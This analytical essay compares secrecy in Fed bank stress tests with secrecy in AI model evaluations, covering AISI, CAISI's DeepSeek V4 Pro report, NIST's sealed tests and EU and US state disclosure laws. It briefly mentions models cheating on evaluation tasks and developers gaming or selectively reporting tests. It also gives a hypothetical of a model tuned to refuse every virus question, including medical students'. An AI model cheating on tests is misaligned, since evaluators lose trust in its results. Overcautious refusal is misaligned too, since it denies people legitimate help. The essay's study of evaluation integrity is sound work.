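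Barr, a Fed governor who used to lead its bank supervision, likens full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". His main example of gaming comes from the late 2010s, when some banks bought cheap, short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but offered little real protection, because renewing them in an actual downturn would have become too expensive. The example shows that banks will game a test if they can, but it is weaker evidence for secrecy, because the banks did this while the full models were secret and supervisors eventually dealt with it.

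#### How secrecy can make banks too cautious

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) examine a drawback of secrecy that Barr's example leaves out. A bank that doesn't know how the regulator will judge an asset may not invest in it, even if doing so would benefit society.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank would earn 2 from a useful kind of loan and lose 10 if it failed the stress test. It thinks there's a 30% chance that the regulator's secret model treats such loans harshly enough to make it fail. Its expected loss from lending is 3, which exceeds the 2 it would earn, so it doesn't lend. If the regulator publishes a lenient model, the bank lends, but it also learns which bad loans have risks the model underestimates, and may make those too.

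The regulator could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier. If the chance of failing fell to 15%, the expected cost would be 1.5, and the bank would lend. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be best, for example if capital shortfalls are not very costly. An earlier version of their paper (2017) instead gives the condition that the regulator is sufficiently uncertain about the banks' characteristics.

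For AI, these conditions conflict. A reviewer often knows little about a new model, which favours disclosure, but releasing a dangerous model could do great harm, which favours secrecy. Excessive caution seems likely in AI too. A developer facing a secret safeguard test might make its model refuse every question about viruses, including those from medical students.

#### The proposals of 2025

Banks had complained about the tests for years, and in December 2024 their trade associations sued the Fed. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to take public comments on its models and scenarios. The proposal included the equations, variables and coefficients in each model, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. The board voted 6–1 in favour, with Barr against.

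Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued that the tests had not been transparent enough, had swung unreasonably from year to year and had lacked a meaningful appeals process, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Banks have an obvious interest in lower requirements, but outsiders also objected to the secrecy. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec argues that confidentiality prevents anyone from independently checking how well the models perform, and that inaccurate models could misallocate banks' resources.

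Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, gave ten objections, several of which would apply to other kinds of test:

- Banks could shift into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. If many banks chose the same assets, this could endanger the whole financial system.
- Banks would complain about models that overestimate their losses and keep quiet about those that underestimate them.
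- A long annual process of comment could stop the Fed from updating its models quickly.
- Banks might put less work into managing their own risks and concentrate on the Fed's models.
- The Fed can't take the details back if publication turns out to be a mistake.

The second objection applies even if nobody cheats. Suppose half of a regulator's estimates are 10 too high and half 10 too low, so they're right on average. If the banks get all the high ones corrected, the estimates will be 5 too low on average. A reviewer who invites comments on an evaluation plan would have the same problem if most replies came from developers.

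Barr cites supervisors' stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a precedent for slow updating. He says the tests became formulaic before the financial crisis and missed growing risks.

Barr also objected to changes in the models. New versions of three models would have projected about $115 billion more capital in the 2024 or 2025 tests. The Fed expected changes to a fourth model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted they would. Because the Fed revised its models and published them in the same package, it will be hard to tell whether the revisions or the publication caused any fall in capital requirements.

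#### What has happened since

In February 2026, the Fed left the existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so that it could consider public comments before calculating new ones. Bowman said the delay would let the Fed correct any deficiencies in its models. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* and saw the freeze as a sign that the tests were already stagnating. A one-year delay while a new system starts is weak evidence of permanent stagnation, but it shows that consultation can leave banks with outdated requirements.

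According to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, another board member acknowledged that publishing scenarios early might lead banks to adjust their balance sheets, but thought the freeze reduced this risk for 2026. In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that all 32 banks had stayed above their minimum capital requirements. This is weak evidence about gaming, since the results didn't affect how much capital the banks had to hold.

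The Fed adopted the final rules on September 30, again by a 6–1 vote, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. It will ask for public comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that two provisions of the final framework came from earlier comments.

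TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. A bank should therefore gain less from protecting itself against only one of them. From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the reforms together to roughly halve the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements without materially changing the total.

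Publishing the models may have little to do with that reduction. If a bank's results in different years were independent, averaging two years' results would by itself halve the typical year-to-year change.

Barr voted against the final rules and thinks they will significantly weaken the test. He would have preferred that the Fed stop using it to set capital requirements, raise those requirements separately, and keep its models secret. That would remove the legal reason for taking public comments. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants the Fed to use the test as a flexible way to find weaknesses, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Reviewers of AI models could similarly publish the rules for tests that decide a release and keep exploratory tests more secret.

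Nobody yet knows whether publication will lead to more gaming. The Fed will not use models revised after public comment to set requirements until 2027. Barr complained that the Fed had acknowledged gaming would increase but had not estimated by how much.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A bank that reads the Fed's stress-test equations must decide to buy different assets before its result changes, and supervisors can look for suspicious purchases in its accounts. An AI model can memorise test items that end up in its training data without anyone deciding to put them there, and this contamination is harder to detect.

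The Fed's equations and coefficients are also more like a scoring rule than a set of questions. The scenario is closer to test material, but the Fed can replace it each year by changing the paths of unemployment, house prices and other variables, which takes far less work than replacing hundreds of expert-written tasks. So even if the Fed's experiment goes well, it will be better evidence for publishing a plan's methods than for publishing its tasks.

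Large banks are also legally required to take the Fed's test, and a bad result means they must hold more capital. Many AI developers invite their reviewers and could stop doing so, although some AI laws now carry penalties. In Lazear's model, a weak penalty is a reason to announce the areas that a reviewer may test, because the developer won't fix anything if those areas are secret. The reviewer can announce the areas without revealing the tasks, which fits Truong and colleagues' argument for making a test's design public and keeping its content hidden.

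## How government institutes keep tests hidden

Government institutes don't always divide a test the way Truong and colleagues suggest. The UK's institute started out in 2024 by keeping both its methods and its tasks confidential. The US institute, CAISI, published its methods in some detail and hid only a few of its tests, until Trump administration officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to pause its public reports. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, also has an older approach, in which developers hand over their software and NIST runs it on data they never see.

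### The UK's AI Security Institute

AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, wrote in a statement of its approach that it kept the details of its methodology confidential because revealing them could allow manipulation (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information.

Hiding methods from the public does little to prevent manipulation unless AISI also hides them from the company whose model it is testing.

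The same statement described harmless tests in some detail and dangerous ones only briefly. AISI gave both the set-up and the results of a test for bias in career advice. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, but only 13% of the time when the parents were less affluent. For a test of microbiology knowledge, AISI reported only that it had 101 questions and that models' accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. It seems sensible that a reader could roughly rebuild the first test but not the second.

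#### What AISI writes down in advance

In October 2024, the AI Security Institute listed what its staff prepare before they start work on a model. It calls this preregistration, and it has four parts:

- The background, including the risk model and the relevant literature.
- The methodology, which covers the tasks, the baselines (scores of humans or other models, for comparison), the scoring and the planned analysis.
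- The protocols that staff will follow for elicitation.
- The overall form of the results, including the headline statements that staff expect to make.

The preregistration leaves out the final prompts, tools and settings, because staff can only choose them after trying the model. This is reasonable for a capability test, which aims to find a model's best performance, and AISI reduces the risk of overfitting by tuning on different tasks from the ones it scores. But unless the protocol sets a limit, someone reading only the preregistration couldn't tell whether staff tried five prompts or five hundred.

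Unlike the invented cyber plan, the list also has no threshold or decision rule. AISI said it aimed to define in advance which results would put a model above a threshold. A decision rule would have been odd, since AISI had already said it wasn't responsible for companies' release decisions. Its preregistration therefore commits AISI to a method without committing the developer to anything.

AISI gives mostly practical reasons for preregistering. It wants staff to know what the report will look like, to have less to do during a short testing period, and to leave time for quality checks. It doesn't mention stopping staff from choosing a convenient analysis after seeing the results, although preregistration should help with that too. Its research directors and external advisers give feedback, but AISI doesn't describe any public register, so outsiders can't compare the final report with the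 original plan, as they could with the registered study of p-hacking.

#### How much to tell the companies

AISI also asks companies for non-logging guarantees (promises not to record its prompts). It left open how much to tell them about its methods, but it wanted to share enough for them to trust the results and fix their models "without revealing our full testing methodology". These aims conflict most in safeguard tests, where telling a company which style of request got past its safeguards reveals part of the test.

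In the invented plan, the developer sees everything except the tasks. AISI seems to want developers to know less than that. This would make it harder for them to train models on tasks that resemble the test's, but a company can't sensibly promise to delay a release because of a result from a method it hasn't seen.

Companies also share information with AISI, which wants regular discussions with a company's own testers, before and during the test, about elicitation techniques and internal evaluation results. AISI divides its staff into groups that see only what they need, and gives each main company and each pre-release exercise its own code name.

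#### Whether AISI has become more open

AISI now publishes a good deal about how it tests models in general. Anyone can use its Inspect software, which sends tasks to a model, gives it tools and grades its answers. CAISI uses it too. AISI has also released a Frontier AI Trends Report, guidance on elicitation and on grading long answers, and a study of how larger computing budgets raise scores on hacking tasks. In reports on individual tests, AISI sometimes discloses its own mistakes, such as the accidentally impossible task in the July 2026 report on cheating.

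AISI has become more open since its February 2024 statement, but mainly about its general methods and findings. It doesn't seem to publish its preregistrations for particular models, even after those models are released. Outsiders can therefore learn how AISI usually tunes prompts, but not whether it followed its plan for a particular model. Publishing old preregistrations with the tasks and sensitive risk analysis removed would fix much of this. It would also give developers some help in training models on tasks that resemble the next test, though perhaps not much more than AISI's published guidance already does.

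### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

On May 1, 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI could run the model on cloud servers it controlled, so DeepSeek didn't receive the tasks or have to agree to a plan.

CAISI used nine benchmarks and describes two of them as held out: the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, which CAISI built itself. In PortBench, the model has to rewrite a command-line tool (a program that people operate by typing instructions) in another programming language.

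CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models. DeepSeek's own figures had put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. These are CAISI's scores for DeepSeek and two US models:

| Benchmark | Availability | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91% | 90% | 87% |
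| FrontierScience (science problems) | Public | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Public | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 46% | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) | 32% |
| PortBench (programming) | Private | 60% | 44% | 41% |
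| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 63% | 46% | No result |

DeepSeek is one point behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond but 16 and 17 points behind on the two unpublished tests. A reader familiar with contamination might conclude that DeepSeek trained its model on the public questions.

#### Why the gap doesn't prove contamination

Translating a program or finding the rule behind a puzzle, as the hidden tests require, takes different skills from answering GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions about chemistry. A model can therefore be good at GPQA-Diamond and mediocre at the hidden tests, or the reverse, without having seen any of the questions beforehand.

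DeepSeek also trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, so a large gap can appear on a public test too. However, CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on that benchmark from only some of the tasks.

GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same profile as DeepSeek, with 87% on GPQA-Diamond and 41% on PortBench. If that pattern proved contamination, OpenAI's model would be contaminated too. It seems at least as likely that some models can match a stronger one on exam questions but fall behind on longer practical tasks.

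High scores also make differences between models harder to detect. On PortBench, Opus 4.6's odds of success were 1.5 (60 to 40), nearly twice DeepSeek's odds of about 0.8. On ARC-AGI-2 the ratio is 2.0. If Opus also had twice DeepSeek's odds on GPQA-Diamond, it would score about 95% to DeepSeek's 90%, a gap of 5 points. CAISI's later figures put the standard error of DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score at about 2 points. If Opus's score has a similar error and the runs were independent, the true gap could range from about 5 points in DeepSeek's favour to 7 points in Opus's. The GPQA-Diamond scores therefore don't rule out an advantage for Opus as large as the one on the hidden tests.

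The mathematics scores are harder to explain this way, because DeepSeek did slightly better than Opus on all three tests. DeepSeek may be better at competition mathematics, or it may have seen some of the problems. The largest difference is 5 points on a 30-problem test, or about one and a half problems.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the same pattern in another downloadable Chinese model. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA-Diamond, the same as Claude Opus 4.8, but trailed it by 19 points on PortBench and by 17 points on ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks.

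To test for contamination, CAISI would need hidden questions that match the public ones, as GIM has. Its existing hidden tests still suggest that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made the model look better than it is, and someone deciding whether to use the model may not need to know why.

#### What outsiders can check

CAISI says it committed to its overall suite of benchmarks in advance and didn't select them based on results. Readers have to take its word for this, because they learned of the commitment at the same time as the results and can't inspect PortBench.

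The criticism about PortBench seems the weaker of the two. Seven of the nine benchmarks are public and anyone can download DeepSeek's model, so other researchers can rerun most of the evaluation. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-2 has the semi-private puzzles and could check that score too, although CAISI averages the results differently. CAISI weighted five fields equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each field equally. If those weights apply to the nine benchmarks above, PortBench makes up a tenth of the total, so removing it probably wouldn't change the conclusion much.

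The choice of benchmarks matters more. For five of the nine benchmarks, CAISI cites its 2025 report on earlier DeepSeek models, so outsiders can confirm that it was already using them. On these five, DeepSeek averages 90.6% and Opus 4.6 90.2%. On the other four, DeepSeek averages 49% and Opus about 60%. CAISI may have chosen those four long before it saw DeepSeek's results, but readers can't confirm this from the 2025 report, and nearly all of the evidence that DeepSeek is behind Opus comes from those four.

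The claim also covers only the suite, not the weights, and under the same assumption the three benchmarks with large gaps make up half the total. CAISI's comparison chart is selective too. One half shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, and the other shows those from CAISI's suite on which DeepSeek lags behind US models. CAISI can only have picked the second group after seeing the scores.

In CAISI's defence, it published the full table, including the four benchmarks on which DeepSeek beat Opus. It also reported that DeepSeek was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest US model, on five of the seven benchmarks it used to compare costs. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up properly. An institute that wanted to hide everything favourable to a Chinese company wouldn't have done this. But a dated list of the benchmarks and weights,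 or a hash commitment to one, would have answered the criticism.

Publishing the suite in May did let readers see later changes. The GLM-5.2 report uses eight of the same nine benchmarks but replaces ARC-AGI-2, one of the two hidden tests, with ExploitBench. There may be a good reason for the change.

#### The missing description of PortBench

In May, CAISI said it planned to release an in-depth description of PortBench. The GLM-5.2 report, dated July 8, adds only that the score is the maximum percentage of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes. No fuller description seems to have appeared since. Outsiders still don't know which languages the test uses, how many tools it includes or how CAISI chose them.

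The July report allows a rough estimate of the test's size. It gives DeepSeek's score as 43.8%, plus or minus 5.4 points, which appears to be a standard error. Task scores between 0 and 100% with that average can't have a variance above 0.438 × 0.562, or about 0.246. If CAISI calculated the error from differences between tasks, it scored DeepSeek on at most 0.246 / 0.054², or about 84 tasks. That's a small test, and the true size of the 16-point gap between DeepSeek and Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 points if the error for Opus 4.6 is similar to that for Opus 4.8, which scored about the same.

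PortBench may also be better hidden from some developers than from others. For the July report, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models but tested those from OpenAI and Anthropic through cloud services, so PortBench tasks passed through systems outside its control only when it tested US models. If those companies could read and keep the tasks, they would get any resulting advantage. There's no evidence that this has happened, but a description of PortBench could at least include what the companies have promised.

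### The order to pause public reports

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the administration implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. CAISI would keep testing models internally. The pause came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

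President Trump's AI order, signed on June 2, requires a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government will use this process to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a term that officials had until August 1 to define. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that the scheme is voluntary.

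This could hide results as well as tasks. Senator Ted Budd notes in his June 30 letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026) that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A company could submit its model and not learn how it did. That would protect the test from developers that wanted to tune their models to the score, but it would also prevent developers from fixing problems they didn't know about.

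Budd supported the security agency's role but wanted CAISI to publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helps businesses avoid unsafe products. He also praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. Such comparisons are reasonable for a US agency to make, but if CAISI's supporters value them partly for showing how far behind China is, outsiders have more reason to want evidence that CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance.

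The pause wasn't complete at first, since the GLM-5.2 report came out in July. (Its cover is dated July 8, but it gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so it must have been finished later.) The report lists which benchmarks are public and which are private, explains the computing budgets, and includes scores for Mythos Preview and other US models with some of their safeguards switched off. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the institute had stopped publishing its research.

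National security is a good reason to withhold tasks that show how to attack real systems, and perhaps some detailed results, but not to stop publishing GPQA-Diamond scores. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, quoted by the Associated Press, thinks the administration is presenting model safety as a security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain their decisions in public.

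The institute began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By October 2026, news reports were calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name followed a September order, described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

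The Associated Press reports that the institute has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's, and that officials there have been informally asked to report to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three senior officials would move there. Some critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the institute more influence and money. If the institute keeps both its plans and its results secret, outsiders will struggle to tell which group is right.

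### NIST's sealed tests

In NIST's tests of face recognition software, developers submit their programs and NIST runs them on photographs the developers haven't seen. NIST publishes the test protocol, but the data never leaves NIST, so developers can't collect it. Between June and September 2017, NIST tested 41 algorithms from 16 developers this way, according to its *Software testing*.

This arrangement protects the test better than a no-logging promise because the company sends its software to the institute and the test stays there. It's harder to use with a frontier model, which needs a lot of specialised hardware, unlike a relatively small face recognition program. The company may also not want to give anyone a copy of its most valuable product. The DeepSeek evaluation avoided this problem because the company had already released the model.

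In July 2026, NIST extended the approach with its AI Technology Evaluation, in which outside organisations supply datasets and developers supply models. NIST has published specifications for the first three tasks, which involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The data suppliers learn how well leading models do on their problem, and developers learn how their models compare with others on the same data.

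NIST plans to add tasks to the programme over time, so developers shouldn't be able to fit their models to one small set through repeated submissions, as they could with a single fixed test. Each dataset must be original and inaccessible to others, but NIST has to rely on the data providers for this. A provider that had quietly shared its dataset with a developer could spoil the comparison without NIST noticing.

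The programme shows that NIST considers published specifications compatible with hidden data. However, participation is voluntary and none of the first three tasks tests for dangerous capabilities, so the programme doesn't yet show whether a frontier developer would submit a model for a hacking test that the developer couldn't see.

### Guidance for other evaluators

On January 30, 2026, CAISI released a draft guide called NIST AI 800-2 for anyone who runs automated benchmarks. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that it covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and invited comments until the end of March. (CAISI didn't plan to publish the comments, though it warned that they might be subject to disclosure.)

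*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. Its brief advice on secrecy is that evaluators can reduce the risk of contamination by keeping a benchmark's questions, answers, or both private.

Hiding only the answers lets outsiders check whether the questions are sensible and stops a model from memorising an answer sheet. But a developer could work out many of the answers itself, and it wouldn't need them to train a model to fail a test for dangerous capabilities.

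The guide also advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible, and it expects most to start by looking through public benchmarks. An evaluator can't easily inspect someone else's private benchmark. The guide doesn't say which concern should take priority. That probably depends on the decision, since a company choosing a chatbot can tolerate more contamination than a reviewer deciding whether a model is dangerous.

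For elicitation, the guide recommends three separate sets of tasks: a few for exploration, about 70–80% of the total for tuning prompts, and 20–30% for the final score. It treats these percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks usually matters more. The invented cyber plan, for example, has 130 tasks, 30 for practice and 100 for the test. Following the percentages would leave only 26 to 39 for the test. With 30 test tasks, a model that truly solves 22% of such tasks would score below the 20% threshold about one time in three, compared with a little over one in four with 100. Because hidden tasks are expensive, a reviewer with few of them may prefer to tune on public ones.

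The guide calls preregistration best practice and describes it in almost the same words AISI used in 2024, but it doesn't tell evaluators to publish the plan. It recommends that they record which settings they tried and discarded, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair. Others can do this only if they can see the records.

The guide also leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. A reviewer whose plan has an agent attack simulated systems, like the invented plan, would have to look elsewhere for much of the advice.

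Less is public about how the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the European Commission, would test models itself. The EU belongs to the network, so the guide probably gives some idea of what the EU considers good practice. According to the guide, the EU's code of practice for developers requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but these general requirements don't show which of its own tasks or thresholds the AI Office would keep secret.

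### Access to the models

AISI's access to US models became less certain in 2026. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models at the time, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. AISI hadn't tested Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it on September 1. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access.

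Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The report concerned models launched on September 22, including Claude Opus 5.5, and a senior US official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model. AISI had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so going second doesn't always prevent pre-release testing.

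In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express notes that the announcement didn't list all the models. Narayan was confident that testing would continue but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

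Uncertain access weakens AISI's bargaining position when it asks a company not to log its prompts, because the company may be able to refuse access altogether. Testing after US agencies also leaves AISI less time. The US order of June 2026 lets companies give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release. If a company gave the full 30 days and US agencies took the first three weeks, AISI would have nine days. In 2024, AISI allowed one to two weeks for its quickest tests, including quality checks and reporting, and several weeks for its most thorough ones. Writing and approving the methods in advance would save some time, but AISI would probably still have to leave out much of the work that requires human experts.

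## What laws and codes require developers to publish

Government institutes mostly decide how much of a test to reveal. Developers have less choice, because the EU, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules on what the makers of the most advanced models must write down, report and publish. A developer generally has to write a framework (a policy on how it identifies and handles catastrophic risks) and report on each new model around the time of its release. None of the rules seems to require it to publish the plan for testing a particular model before the testing starts.

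| | What the public gets | What only an authority gets | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Summaries of the framework and of the report on each model, where risk makes this necessary | The full framework and the full report | Rules apply from August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California | The framework and, at release, summaries of risk assessments and their results | Summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models | In force since January 2026 |
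| New York | As in California, but the framework must go into detail | As in California | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | As in California, plus results of yearly audits | As in California | Some duties from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which mostly means the most advanced ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can comply by following a voluntary code or by other appropriate methods. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that deals with dangerous capabilities.

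A developer that signs the code must write a framework that defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains how the developer will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The framework must also describe when the developer will run lighter tests during development. It can describe processes at a high level, so it probably doesn't have to include the tasks or the number of attempts. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before release and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it, so the AI Office should have it at least a week before the model comes out.

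The report on a particular model is much more detailed. It includes:

- All the evaluation results that help to explain the model's systemic risks, with a description of the tests, tasks, scoring and elicitation.
- At least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks for them.
- Any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.
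- The developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions in which those reasons would no longer hold.

For the invented cyber plan, the AI Office would learn how the reviewer chose the tasks, how many attempts the model had and what it scored. A developer that ran the test five times would presumably have to report all five scores, not just the lowest.

Five random samples are likely to include an example of a common problem but could easily miss a rare one. If 30% of a test's tasks were broken, as in SWE-bench Pro, five samples would include at least one broken task about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), although someone would still have to notice it. If the model cheated in 4.8% of its attempts, the highest rate CAISI found in its own logs, five samples would include a cheating attempt only about 22% of the time. The AI Office would need about 61 samples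 for a 95% chance of seeing one.

If an outside evaluator hides its tasks from the developer, the developer can't include samples of them in its report. The code allows outside evaluators to send the AI Office information directly about the access and resources they had, but it doesn't clearly allow them to send samples the same way. An evaluator with a held-out test would probably have to arrange with the AI Office to submit samples directly.

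The developer normally delivers the report by the time it releases the model. It can take another 15 business days if it sends an interim report first and the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. The interim report has to justify the release but doesn't have to describe the tests, so the AI Office might not learn how the developer tested a model until three weeks after customers started using it.

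#### What the public sees in the EU

The developer must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code doesn't require it to say what it removed. The code sets no deadline for publishing the summaries. If a model is at least as safe as an earlier one that qualifies as a safe reference, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of that model's report.

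A public summary only has to include "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. Readers of a summary for the invented plan might learn that an outside evaluator tested the model's hacking ability and that the developer considered the remaining risk acceptable, but not necessarily that the threshold was 20 tasks or that the model had solved 24.

The developer also has to keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least 10 years after release and give it to the AI Office on request. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* links this to documentation the AI Act itself requires, so a developer that doesn't sign the code probably has to keep something similar.

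#### Keeping test data out of training

The code gives outside evaluators some of the protection that AISI has to negotiate with each company. Before release, a developer mustn't store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an evaluator's tests without express permission. After release, it may use evaluators' results to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it still needs permission to train its models on the inputs or outputs. It must also have a policy that normally limits any delay it imposes on publishing an evaluator's findings to 30 business days.

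The protection is weaker for the developer's own tests. The code lists keeping test data out of training, for instance by respecting canary strings, only as one example of how a developer might show that its results are valid.

Evaluators still can't check whether a developer keeps these promises. But a written commitment that covers every signatory is better than depending on each evaluator's bargaining power, especially if the evaluator is a small nonprofit the company could easily replace.

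### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its most important duties apply to those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses whether a model has reached them, and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A smaller developer only has to publish basic information such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, even if its model is just as capable.

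The bill requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, it doesn't set particular standards for these disclosures. A developer could therefore promise in its framework to hold back any model that "substantially helps" a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, without mentioning capture-the-flag tasks or a score of 20. Giving a model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as deploying it, so the evaluator can finish testing before the developer has to publish anything about that model.

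A developer in California might be able to change a published threshold after seeing a bad result, because the law allows 30 days to publish a material change to a framework, along with a justification. Suppose a company's framework sets the threshold at 20 and its model scores 24. The company could raise the threshold to 30 on March 1, release the model on March 2, and publish the change on March 31. The company must comply with its own framework, and a court might not let it rely on a change that the public hadn't yet seen, but the law doesn't clearly require it to publish the change before relying on it.

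The ban on materially false or misleading statements may do more to prevent selective reporting. If a developer ran a test five times and summarised only the lowest score, it might mislead readers about catastrophic risk even though the score was accurate. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that honestly considered the other runs faulty would have a defence.

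New York's law is almost the same as California's. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the topics in its framework, while California requires only a description of how it approaches them. The amended act also has a section on rulemaking, so officials may eventually clarify how much detail is enough. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that enforcement won't start until January 2027.

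California and New York treat models that a company uses internally differently from those it releases. A large developer must send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose the other schedule, while New York has to agree to it. Both states exempt the summaries from their public records laws. The public can read a company's general policy on internal use, but neither law gives it a right to see the assessments.

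### Illinois and its audits

Illinois adopted similar rules on July 6, 2026, and added yearly audits by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says Illinois was the first state to require such audits and describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, describes them as harmonised enough to amount to a national standard. The second view seems closer to the truth on what developers must disclose about evaluations, because the California and New York texts match almost word for word and Illinois requires the same kinds of documents.

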